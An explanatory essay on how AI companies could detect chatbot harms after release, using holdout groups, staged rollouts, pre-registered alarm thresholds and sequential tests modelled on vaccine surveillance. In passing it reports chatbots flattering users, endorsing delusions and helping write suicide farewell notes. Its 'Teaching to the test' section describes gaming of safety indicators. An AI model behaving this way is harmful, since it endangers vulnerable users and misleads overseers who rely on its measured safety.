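Another complaint is that staged release is unfair to those who wait. *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an AFP story in Gulf News, reports that selected cybersecurity and business customers got that model first. If early access brings an advantage, this order favors organizations that already have a lot of money and expertise. A lottery would be fairer, since a poor region would have the same chance of going first as a rich one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes another remedy,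 a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access. Researchers with early access could then publish unflattering results without worrying that the company would remove them from the list. But picking early users by judgment would lose the advantage of random order, so the board would do better to choose who is eligible and then draw lots.

How unfair a delay is also depends on what people are waiting for. When nobody knows whether a friendlier chatbot is good or bad for its users, the people who wait may turn out to be better off. People waiting for a tool that prevents medical errors are probably worse off, and the case for a long delay is much weaker.

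Finally, people in the waiting regions can use a rival's chatbot. Suppose 30 percent of them get the same feature elsewhere, and it affects them in the same way. The difference between regions shrinks to 70 percent of its true size, and the trial needs about twice as many people to detect it (1/0.7² ≈ 2). If every company adds the feature in the same month, hardly any difference remains to measure.

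It is better to keep people who switched to a rival's chatbot in the analysis, and to ask everyone in each survey which chatbots they use. Dropping the switchers would undo the randomisation, because people who go looking for a feature differ from people who wait for it, and researchers can't identify the same kind of people in the early regions to drop them too. With everyone included, the comparison estimates the effect of one company's release in a country where its rivals' products are also available. That is the relevant effect for a company deciding whether to go ahead, but a regulator considering a rule for the whole industry would need to know the effect of the feature itself.

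## Holdout groups: keeping a comparison after launch

Once a staged rollout reaches everyone, researchers have no one without the feature to compare against. To keep a comparison, the company can withhold the feature from a small, randomly chosen holdout group for months or years.

Facebook has kept a holdout group for advertising since 2013. When people open an account, the company randomly assigns 0.5 percent of them to see almost no ads, and it does not tell them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group to find out whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users. In spring 2022, they offered 13,449 users without ads and 39,717 users with ads a randomly chosen sum to give up Facebook for a month. The median user wanted $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 95 percent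 confidence interval implies that ads reduce Facebook's value to the median user by a tenth at most. (Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta during the research.)

Facebook set up the group to check that its systems were working, so nobody had to foresee the question about value. Researchers could have used the same survey to ask about loneliness or depression, so a holdout can help them study a harm that nobody suspected at launch. The survey also shows why usage data are a poor substitute for asking people, since users with ads spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook but valued it about as much as users without ads.

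### How a holdout differs from other comparisons

A/B tests also assign users at random, but most end before a slow effect can appear. They typically last three days to three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

In trials that pay people to stop using a product, participants know they are giving up something they are used to. People in a holdout group have never had the feature, are not paid, and may not know which group they are in, so their expectations are less likely to affect their answers.

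Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges that had Facebook with colleges that didn't have it yet, which was possible only until Facebook opened to everyone. A company can keep a holdout for as long as it likes. But people in a holdout live and work among people who have the feature, so a holdout misses many of the effects users have on one another that a comparison of whole colleges includes.

### Effects that take a year to settle

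People who see a lot of poor ads in search results learn to ignore ads, a habit that Google's researchers call ads blindness. To measure this habit separately from the immediate effect of changing the ads, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, showed two groups of users different ads, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ads. Any difference in how often the groups clicked after that had to come from what they had learned.

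This method produces no result until the end, so the researchers added a second comparison. Each day they showed the changed ads to a new random sample of other users, for that day only, and compared them with people who had seen the changed ads for weeks, so they could watch the habit form. Across ten changes to the ads, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. Partly because of such studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

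An AI company could borrow the first method. After giving only one group a warmer chatbot for a year, it could give both groups the same version for a month. If one group were still lonelier, the year of use would have had an effect that continued after the groups stopped using different versions.

Pandora, a US internet radio service, ran a longer experiment with almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes nine groups, each with 1 percent of listeners, and a control group with another 10 percent. The nine groups had three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Pandora could not find an advertiser for every slot, so the group with the most ads heard about 5.0 an hour and the group with the fewest heard 2.7.

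In the final month, each additional ad per hour reduced listening time by about 2 percent. The effect had grown for 12 to 15 months before leveling off. A one-month experiment would have found an effect only a third as large, and detecting it would have taken about nine times as many people.

*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months. Listening again took more than a year to level off, but the number of people buying subscriptions leveled off in less than six months. A holdout may therefore need to run longer for some outcomes than for others. These experiments show that people can keep adjusting to a small, repeated annoyance for a year. None of them measured mood, so they cannot show how long a chatbot's effect on loneliness would take to level off.

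An effect can even reverse over time. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook holdout in which some users had fewer of the ranking rules that push down low-quality posts, such as clickbait. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A flattering chatbot could plausibly follow the same pattern, with people enjoying it at first and tiring of it later, but nobody has published a two-year comparison.

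Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Netflix analysis of 200 A/B tests, in which the results after two weeks and after two months led to the same decision 95 percent of the time. But two months is still short, and the tests measured outcomes such as whether people kept using the service. Companies also tend to stop tests when early results look very bad, so there is less long-run evidence about harmful changes than about good ones.

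Most product changes do not need a holdout. *SQR* (2018), a paper on how to run online experiments, warns that people learn nothing from most long holdouts. It recommends them only when there is a clear question and strong reason to think people's responses will change over time. A new button rarely meets that test, but a chatbot that remembers a user's secrets probably does.

### What a company could withhold from a chatbot

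| What the held-out group lacks | What the comparison estimates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole service | The effect of having access to this company's chatbot | People can open an account with a rival |
| A year of new models | The combined effect of a year of updates | Nobody can tell which update mattered |
| One feature, such as memory, voice or a more agreeable tone | The effect of adding that feature | It says little about chatbots as a whole |

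Withholding the whole service from a holdout group is no longer realistic. If OpenAI turned away a random 1 percent of people who tried to sign up, many would soon use Gemini instead. This design would have worked best in late 2022, when ChatGPT had no close rival. It could work again for a new kind of product if the company had too little computing power to serve everyone and assigned access by lottery.

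Keeping a group on last year's model would show whether a company's updates, taken together, are making its users better or worse off. Sigerson and colleagues note that many long experiments already work this way, with one group receiving a stream of changes and the other none. But the company would have to keep running an old model for a small number of people, who would miss out on better medical advice as well as a friendlier tone. It would also be wrong to deny them a fix for a known danger, such as a model that encourages delusions. Both groups would therefore have to get safety fixes, so the comparison would not measure the effect of those fixes.

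A feature is the easiest thing to withhold from a holdout group. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend studying specific changes to social media instead of its total effect, because a small change can stay in place longer and a company or regulator can use the result to decide what to do.

A company could also test two features at once, as Pandora did when it varied the number of ad breaks separately from the number of ads in each break. It could give a more agreeable chatbot to half of the users who have the memory feature and half of those who don't. Researchers could then find out whether the agreeable tone does more harm when the chatbot also remembers past conversations.

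In a holdout, people also keep using the chatbot as they normally would. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial with the same design as the one by Fang and colleagues. Emotional support accounted for 43 percent of conversations among participants assigned to personal topics, compared with about 10 percent among those who could talk about anything. Assigning topics is useful for studying emotional conversations, but it would misrepresent a feature's effect on ordinary users.

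### When held-out users go to a rival

Rival products dilute a holdout just as they dilute a staged rollout. If 40 percent of the held-out group get the same feature elsewhere, an effect of 0.06 SD shrinks to 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036 SD, and the number of people needed rises from 4,400 per group to:

15.7 / 0.036² ≈ 12,100

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a Microsoft trial in which 66 large firms randomly gave some workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, and withheld it from others for six months. More than 7,000 workers took part. ChatGPT had been available for nearly a year when the trial began, so workers without Copilot could use that instead. The trial therefore estimates the effect of adding Copilot when other AI tools were easy to get.

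If researchers know that 40 percent of the held-out group have the feature anyway, they can divide 0.036 by 0.6 to recover the full effect of 0.06 SD. The division also increases the margin of error, so they still need just as many people. The company cannot see what its users do on a rival's service, so it has to rely on users' survey answers.

A company with 1.2 billion weekly users can easily find 12,100 people. It also has enough users to detect a 20 percent rise in new cases of psychosis. With 40 percent dilution, that would take about 5 million people per group for a year, rather than the 1.7 million needed without dilution, but 5 million is only about 0.4 percent of ChatGPT's users. The company would also need a way to learn about diagnoses.

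Bias from people leaving the service is harder to deal with. By the end of Pandora's experiment, the group with the most ads had about 3 percent fewer weekly listeners than the group with the fewest. If a chatbot feature drove away an extra 3 percent of users, and their mood was on average 1 SD worse than everyone else's, a survey inside the app would miss them and overstate the average mood of people given the feature by 0.03 SD. That error is almost as large as the diluted effect of 0.036 SD. To avoid it, researchers would have to collect contact details before the holdout starts and survey everyone, including people who have left.

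### Why randomising individuals can mislead

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that experiments on individuals don't reliably show how social media affects a society. Most of their reasons involve spillover, feedback over time, or effects that do not reverse when people stop using social media. These three problems apply to chatbots to different degrees.

On a social network, spillover happens through ordinary use of the product. A person with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared. A holdout can also affect people outside it. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that connect two users and work only if neither is in the holdout. If 10 percent of users are in the holdout, everyone else loses the feature for about 10 percent of their contacts.

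A private conversation with a chatbot contains no posts from friends, so this kind of spillover mostly disappears, but AI use can still affect the holdout group through relationships. If people now ask AI the questions they used to ask each other, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, someone in the holdout may become lonelier because their colleagues no longer come to them. Comparing the holdout with users would then understate the harm.

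Spillover can also exaggerate a benefit. If a chatbot helps people write better job applications, its users may get jobs that would otherwise have gone to people in the holdout. The users would be better off than the holdout, even if the number of people with jobs stayed the same.

Withholding a feature from some entire regions, as well as from individuals elsewhere, would reveal both kinds of spillover. Suppose 20 percent of people are lonely in regions without the feature, while in regions with it, 24 percent of users and 22 percent of the individuals in the holdout are lonely. An ordinary holdout would show an effect of two percentage points, but the total effect on users is four.

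Feedback over time is at least as serious a problem for chatbots as for social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of long-term smokers who stop for two weeks. They become irritable and gain weight, so in a two-week trial, smoking would appear to be good for mood and weight. The health benefits of stopping take much longer to appear. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company might also feel worse for the first two weeks without it but better after six months. People in a holdout group don't have withdrawal symptoms because they never had the feature, and the holdout can last long enough to reveal slow effects.

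A chatbot with memory may also adapt to a user while the user adapts to it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe this kind of loop on YouTube, where recommendations both follow and change a viewer's tastes. A long holdout captures such a loop if it happens within one person's account, but not if it runs through the training of the next model. Sigerson and colleagues point out that an algorithm can learn from both groups' data. If a company trains its next model on ratings from users who enjoy flattery, people in the holdout may get a more flattering chatbot too.

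The best argument for starting a holdout at launch is that some effects persist after people stop using a feature. A short break from a chatbot cannot show what years of use did, so the comparison group needs to be people who never had the feature. Nearly everyone who could join a chatbot holdout today has already used chatbots, so a holdout started now can measure the lasting effect of a new feature but not the effect of the past four years of chatbot use.

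### Consent and the 2014 Facebook experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, an effect of 0.02 SD. Detecting an effect that small takes about 39,000 people per group, and Facebook had about 155,000.

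The publication caused an outcry. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the main complaints were that participants had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms of service and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its ethics program did not cover the study because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal's editor, Verma (2014), wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. He also noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research with people. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, report that the backlash surprised Facebook and the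 lead researcher, and that both apologized.

Facebook deliberately made some people's feeds gloomier to see how they would react, and few people would expect that from a company's terms of service. That is a reason to object to the experiment, though it can seem odd to object only when a company changes its product for some people and measures the result. Companies also change their products for everyone without asking. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, reached hundreds of millions of people who had not consented to it.

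A holdout is easier to defend because the people in it keep the product they already had. As with a staged rollout, the delay is fair only while nobody knows whether the feature helps. A holdout would therefore be fair for a friendlier tone but not for better responses to suicidal users. Teenagers are the hardest case. Existing trials leave them out, so they need the research most, but enrolling them would normally require a parent's permission as well as their own.

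A company can ask for consent without ruining the comparison if it asks before assigning people to groups. It can tell them that some participants will get a new feature later than others, without saying what the feature is or which group they are in. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the result may not hold for all users, but the holdout group and the group that gets the feature will still be alike. If people can refuse only after they learn what they are missing, those who want the feature most will leave the holdout, and the groups will no longer be comparable. Participants should still be free to leave at any time, and researchers can ask those who leave to keep answering the surveys.

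### When to stop

A company also needs to decide in advance what would end the holdout early. If researchers test for a difference at the usual 5 percent level five times over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. A common solution is to require stronger evidence in the earlier tests. With five equally spaced tests, the difference might have to exceed 4.6 standard errors at the first, 2.6 at the third and 2.04 at the last, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. For suicide or psychosis, a company could reasonably accept more false alarms to catch a real harm sooner.

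If the feature turns out to be harmful, the company should remove it for everyone else, and if it is beneficial, the people in the holdout should get it. An early result close to zero is a poor reason to end the holdout. After one month, Pandora had seen only a third of the eventual effect. Facebook began sending some users only the most relevant notifications, and Sigerson and colleagues report that these users spent less time on the site at first, but more than the control group after a year. If Facebook had judged the change on the early figures, it might have abandoned it.

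Stopping rules offer limited protection because a holdout doesn't delay the release. If a company holds out 1 percent of 1.2 billion users, the other 99 percent have the feature from the first day, and a harm that takes a year to detect will have had a year to affect them. A company with serious worries could do the opposite and give the feature to only 1 percent for a year. That would protect far more people from a harm but also deprive them of any benefit. Companies are more likely to accept a holdout because they lose few sales that way.

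### Encouraging use instead of withholding it

If withholding a feature seems unfair, a company can let everyone use it but encourage only a random group to do so, a method called randomised encouragement. For example, OpenAI could invite a randomly chosen half of its users to try voice mode. Suppose 50 percent of the invited group use it, compared with 30 percent of the others, and that using it worsens mood by 0.06 SD. The invitation changes whether people use voice mode for only 20 percent of them, so the groups' average mood differs by 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012 SD. Dividing that difference by 0.2 gives the effect on people who used voice mode because of the invitation.

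Goli and colleagues did a similar calculation for Pandora, because listeners heard a different number of ads than planned. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) also separates the effect of having access to Copilot from the effect of using it, since some workers with access rarely opened it.

This method requires a much larger study, because detecting a difference of 0.012 SD takes about 109,000 people per group, 25 times as many as detecting 0.06 SD. It also assumes that the invitation affects mood only by getting people to use the feature. That is reasonable for a short message about voice mode, but less so for a message that says talking to ChatGPT can relieve loneliness, because reading it might upset or reassure people who never try the feature.

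Encouragement also can't measure the feature's effect on people who would have used it anyway. These people, such as someone who already talks to a chatbot until three in the morning, may be the most at risk. A holdout can include them because it withholds the feature from both keen and reluctant users.

Inviting people to use something that may harm them also raises an ethical problem. A company could instead invite a random group to use a feature less, for example by offering a daily time limit or suggesting that they turn memory off. This brings back the Duolingo problem, since the people who accept will already have used the feature. But OpenAI could start such a study now for features its users have had for more than a year, without taking away anything they wanted to keep.

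## Pre-registered monitoring: deciding in advance what would count as an alarm

A staged rollout or a holdout group gives a company a comparison group, but the company can still choose which outcomes to compare after seeing the results. Suppose it releases a model that has no effect on anyone's well-being and then surveys users on twenty measures, such as sleep and loneliness. If the measures are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will differ significantly between the groups at the 5 percent level. If one measure appears to improve and another appears to get worse, the company could publicize the improvement while a critic publicizes the decline.

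Pre-registered monitoring prevents this. Before the release, the company publishes a plan that fixes five things:

1. The outcomes, defined precisely enough that two analysts would count the same cases.
2. The baseline, meaning the level to expect without the new model.
3. The alarm threshold, meaning how far an outcome has to move from the baseline.
4. The action that follows an alarm, and who has to take it.
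5. The date on which the company will publish the results, whatever they are.

People tend to move a threshold that wasn't fixed in advance. A company might privately intend to act if the depression rate rises by one percentage point. If the survey then shows a rise of 1.3 points and the model is popular, the company can easily find reasons why two points would have been a more sensible cutoff. A critic who sees a rise of 0.4 points is tempted to argue for a lower one.

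Deciding in advance how to respond to an alarm matters too. OpenAI would have delayed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o if it had had a rule that expert testers' misgivings stop a launch until someone has tested for the problem. Setting the publication date in advance makes reassuring results easier to believe, because readers know the company would have had to publish a worrying result on the same day.

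Analysts can still investigate surprises that the plan didn't anticipate. If they notice that users over 70 are sleeping badly, they can report this as an unplanned finding and add sleep to the next plan, so that they can test the finding on new data.

### Telemetry, complaints and incident registries

Companies already collect telemetry, which is automatically recorded data on how people use a product. OpenAI used this kind of data to estimate how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. But collecting telemetry doesn't commit a company to anything, and outsiders don't know which figures it watches or what level would make it act.

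Complaints can reveal problems nobody thought to measure. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update quickly because its flattery affected nearly everyone and people could easily produce funny or shocking examples for social media. Reddit threads about delusions that had developed over weeks drew no comparable response at the time.

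How an agency handles complaints also matters. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to reply, but academics, not the bureau, found the patterns across complaints. US vaccine officials, by contrast, check whether reports of a particular side effect are unusually frequent for a particular vaccine.

AI incident registries mostly collect news stories, so their counts rise with press coverage. For *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, researchers searched a registry run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

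Even an accurate count can mislead if use is growing. The same paper estimates that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60 to 33 percent. These are rough figures that extend OpenAI's data to every chatbot. A plan has to state whether a count or a rate triggers the alarm, because the rate shows whether chatbots are getting safer, while the count shows how many people may need help.

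A different kind of registry could help companies choose which outcomes to monitor. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes a proposal by Orben and Matias for a public list of possible digital harms. A harm could be listed after a few severe incidents, long before anyone had confirmed it, and would move up, down or off the list as evidence arrived. A company could then include the most serious items in its next monitoring plan.

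### Checking every week

The plan must also specify how often analysts will look at the data. As with a holdout, five looks at the 5 percent level give a 14 percent chance of a false alarm. That is lower than the 23 percent for five separate studies, because each look includes all the earlier data. Anyone watching for a serious harm will want to look every week, but weekly looks for a year raise the chance of a false alarm to about 32 percent.

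Sequential tests solve this problem. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) applies one kind of sequential test, which works like a series of bets, to reports of harm. Suppose one group uses the old version of a chatbot, an equally large group uses the new version, and researchers learn of new cases of psychosis one at a time. If the new version has no effect, each case is equally likely to come from either group. If it doubles the risk, each case has a two-thirds chance of coming from the group with the new version.

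The researchers start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 4/3 (two thirds divided by one half) when a case comes from the group with the new version, and by 2/3 (one third divided by one half) when it comes from the other group. If the new version has no effect, a case is equally likely to come from either group, so the score stays the same on average, because the average of 4/3 and 2/3 is 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it. If the new version doubles the risk, the score will reach 20 after about 55 cases on average.

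This test works poorly when the effect is smaller than expected. If the new version raises the risk by 20 percent, about 55 percent of cases will come from its users. The bets assume two thirds, so the score will tend to shrink towards zero, and the new version will appear safe.

*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes a new childhood vaccine for which researchers reached opposite conclusions from the same data, depending on whether they tested for a 20 percent increase in risk or a doubling. The statistician Martin Kulldorff then developed a method, maxSPRT, that estimates the size of the increase from the data, so researchers have to choose only the acceptable chance of a false alarm and the maximum length of the monitoring.

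### How vaccine monitoring works

One of the two main ways the United States monitors vaccines is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers. It works best when a side effect is normally rare, appears suddenly and is much more common after vaccination. RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, became available in late 1998. By July 1999, VAERS had received reports of babies with intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which part of the bowel slides into the next. Later studies found that the risk was more than 20 times as high 3 to 14 days after vaccination. More than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose by the time the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

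Reports can also show who is most at risk. Dai, Gradu and colleagues reanalyzed VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination by comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of vaccinated people. If someone had already suspected myocarditis, the method would have identified men aged 18 to 29 as a high-risk group after 34 to 111 reports, between February 22 and April 20, 2021, depending on the test and how strict it was.

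The comparison also assumes that groups don't differ too much in how readily they report harm. Suppose 10 percent of a chatbot's users are teenagers, but 17.5 percent of the reports of harm concern them. If teenagers report at most 25 percent more readily than the average user, their risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If a news story about teenagers has made their parents three times as likely to report, the figures don't show a higher risk.

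VAERS cannot normally show whether a vaccine caused an illness because, according to Davis, many cases go unreported, some diagnoses are wrong, and the system lacks both the number of people vaccinated and an unbiased comparison group. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and four health plans started in 1990, fills these gaps. It links each person's vaccinations to their later diagnoses, and it grew to cover more than nine million people at a time. In 2005, it began routine weekly analysis of new vaccines.

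In 2005, the US Food and Drug Administration licensed MMRV, which combines the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine with the one for chickenpox. Trials had shown that it caused more fevers than separate injections, but not whether it caused more febrile seizures, the convulsions that some small children have with a fever. In 2006, the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines said it preferred the combined version.

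*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* describes the monitoring that followed. From 2007, researchers checked six outcomes every week, including seizures, arthritis and allergic reactions. They compared the number of seizures in the 42 days after vaccination with the number expected from earlier years. They set the threshold so that the chance of any false alarm over several years of weekly checks would stay below 5 percent.

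The alarm came after children had received only about 43,000 doses between February 2006 and August 2007. At the rates in the final analysis, that many would lead to about 37 seizures between the seventh and tenth days after vaccination, compared with 18 after separate injections. No individual doctor would have noticed the difference. On February 27, 2008, the committee considered these results alongside a study by the manufacturer, Merck, and dropped its preference for MMRV, according to CDC records.

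The researchers continued until 83,107 children had received MMRV and found that it doubled the risk of a seizure in those four days (a ratio of 1.98, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.43 to 2.73). CDC's *MMRV Vaccine Safety Studies* gives the rates as 8.5 per 10,000 children with MMRV and 4.2 with separate injections. That is about one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. The CDC recommended separate injections for the first dose unless parents preferred the combined vaccine.

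The same system also provided reassurance about Menactra, a meningitis vaccine. Soon after its launch, VAERS received several reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The weekly analysis showed no increase in the syndrome. Too few people had been vaccinated to settle the question, but Davis credits the result with helping to keep the vaccination program going. Without it, officials might have stopped giving teenagers a useful vaccine because of what may have been a coincidence.

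Choosing the baseline was difficult. When the researchers tested their system on old data, a newer whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the one it had replaced, although trials had shown the opposite. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures over the same years. Once the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine appeared safer.

*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) combines maxSPRT with empirical calibration, which uses outcomes that the product cannot plausibly affect. Chatbots are unlikely to cause appendicitis, for example, so if cases also appear to rise after a new model comes out, the records have probably changed.

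### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx shows what can happen without this kind of monitoring. It left the US market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Davis notes that some researchers say an unacceptable risk had been visible up to four years earlier. In the meantime, doctors kept prescribing it to thousands of patients.

Intussusception after RotaShield stood out because it is rare and came within two weeks of a dose. Heart attacks are common, and many people who take painkillers are old enough to be at risk anyway. A doctor whose patient had a heart attack after months on Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug.

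A chatbot's effect on depression would resemble the Vioxx case more than the MMRV case, because people use chatbots for months or years, and depression is common and has many causes. Chatbots also lack several features that made the MMRV seizures detectable.

Clinics record who received which vaccine and when, so researchers could check whether particular batches of MMRV were the cause. Vaccines stay the same, so the researchers could combine data on doses given in 2006 and 2008. But health records normally don't include chatbot use, and the models keep changing.

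The timing of vaccine side effects helps too. Because the seizures clustered in four days, the researchers could compare those days with a later period for the same children. This ruled out the explanation that children who got MMRV were more prone to seizures to begin with. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has no unexposed weeks for comparison. A holdout group solves part of this problem, but researchers still need permission to link users' accounts to their health records.

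### A sample plan for a new model

Suppose a company is about to give its chatbot a warmer tone and a longer memory. It withholds both from a randomly chosen group of adults for two years but gives everyone the same safety fixes. Its monitoring plan could cover one common outcome, one rare outcome and one indicator from conversations.

| | Loneliness | Psychosis | Endorsement of delusions |
|---|---|---|---|
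| Outcome | Score on a standard questionnaire | First diagnosis in linked health records | Conversations in which the chatbot endorses a delusional belief |
| Size of each group | 4,500 people completing each survey | 100,000 people | About 280,000 conversations |
| Baseline | Holdout group, adjusted for a survey before release | Holdout group | Holdout group in the same weeks |
| Alarm | At least 0.038 SD worse in any of four surveys | Score of 10 in the betting test | Score of 100 in the betting test |
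| Action | Stop offering the changes to new users; withdraw them if a repeat survey agrees | Doctors check the records within 30 days; withdraw the changes if they confirm the cases | Withdraw the changes within two days, then investigate |
| Publication | Six weeks after each survey | Every three months | Every month |
| Likely time to an answer | 10 weeks for a fast effect, two years for a slow one | One to two years for a doubling | About a week |

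The company surveys people about loneliness before the release and again after 1, 6, 12 and 24 months. If each person's scores correlate at 0.7 over time, the estimated difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.015 SD. Dividing the 5 percent chance of a false alarm equally among the four follow-up surveys sets the alarm threshold at 2.5 standard errors, or 0.038 SD. A true effect of 0.06 SD would cross that threshold in any one survey about 93 percent of the time. To allow for half of the participants dropping out, the company needs to recruit 9,000 people per group.

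The plan should also define an all-clear, such as a 95 percent confidence interval after two years that lies entirely between −0.06 and +0.06 SD. With this many participants, a harmless change would pass about 96 percent of the time. If loneliness improves by at least 0.038 SD, the company could offer the changes to the holdout group early.

For psychosis, the plan accepts up to a 10 percent chance of a false alarm to catch a real harm sooner. At a normal rate of 25 per 100,000 a year, a doubling would produce about 75 cases a year in the two groups together. The score would reach 10 after about 43 cases, which would take about seven months plus the time for the illness to develop and for doctors to diagnose it. Detecting a 20 percent increase would take about 17 years with groups of this size, so the plan has no practical way to catch one.

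The conversation indicator measures the chatbot's behavior rather than its users' health, but it gives a result much sooner because there is so much data. If the old version endorses a delusional belief in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and the new version does so in 2, the score will typically reach 100 after about 84 conversations containing such an endorsement, and clinicians could read all of them.

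The indicator could also miss problems that no single conversation reveals. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, some users appear to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. The company could also follow the same users' conversations for a month and measure how many of those users become steadily more convinced of a strange belief. That would take about six weeks instead of one.

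If the new tone and memory are harmless, the chance of at least one false alarm across the three outcomes over the two years is at most about one in seven. A company that finds this too high can raise the thresholds, but it will then take longer to detect real harms.

### Classifiers that drift

A company has to use software to search millions of conversations for delusions, and a small change in that software's error rate can look like a change in how often the chatbot endorses them. Suppose the chatbot endorses a delusional belief in 0.10 percent of conversations both before and after an update. The software finds all of these but also flags 0.05 percent of conversations by mistake. If the new version's warmer style raises the mistakes to 0.10 percent, the total flagged rises from 0.15 to 0.20 percent, and the chatbot appears to endorse delusions a third more often.

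To guard against this, the company can keep the same version of the flagging software throughout and ask clinicians to read a random sample of conversations every month, without telling them which version of the chatbot was used. The sample has to include conversations that the software did not flag, or nobody will notice the ones it misses. If the company has to replace the software, it can run both versions on the same conversations for a few weeks and publish the difference.

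Clinicians disagree too. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, two raters agreed in only 71 percent of cases on whether an account clearly described delusions. Their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The accounts were short, and full conversations may be easier to judge. A plan should still specify who settles disagreements, because otherwise a company could settle them in its own favor.

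### Teaching to the test

Once a company has promised to act on an indicator, it has a reason to improve the indicator without helping users. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) calls the general problem "proxy failure" and gives chatbots' flattery as an example.

Recent tests show how this could happen with safety indicators. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but many would urge a user to seek support and help write a farewell note in the same reply. An indicator that counted mentions of a crisis line would score that reply as a success.

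One precaution is to publish the definition of the outcome but leave the exact test conversations with an outside body, so that the company can't train its model on them. The survey and health records provide another check on the conversation indicator. If the indicator improves for two years while users' loneliness or rate of psychosis gets worse, the company should stop relying on it.

### Publicity

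News coverage can distort every source in the plan, though not equally. After a widely reported suicide, more families will send in reports, doctors may ask more patients about chatbots, and survey participants may blame their low mood on AI. Comparing randomly assigned groups removes most of this distortion, because people in both groups read the same news. But if a story is about the new memory feature, people who have it may worry more than people who don't. The company could ask survey participants what they have heard about the feature and publish the answers with the results.

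The company's announcement of an alarm can itself prompt many reports, so reports that arrive afterward only weakly confirm the alarm. Diagnoses that doctors made before the announcement are better evidence.

### Keeping conversations and diagnoses apart

The monitoring plan requires two kinds of private information, and neither the company nor the hospitals should need to see both. The Vaccine Safety Datalink deals with a similar problem by keeping each health plan's records behind its own firewall. A coordinating center sends out the analysis code, and each health plan runs it and sends back weekly files with only five to ten variables, such as the number of people vaccinated and the number with each outcome, by age and sex.

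Davis warns that researchers always want more detail. Each added detail slows the weekly work and, in chatbot monitoring, would also make it easier to identify someone. For example, a file that shows one new case of psychosis among 19-year-old women in a small town is not anonymous.

For chatbots, an independent center could hold the list of consenting users and send hospitals only coded identities and group assignments. The hospitals would return the number of new diagnoses in each group, so the company would never learn who had become ill. Transluce's study used a simpler version of this, in which OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own users' chats and shared anonymized patterns instead of conversations.

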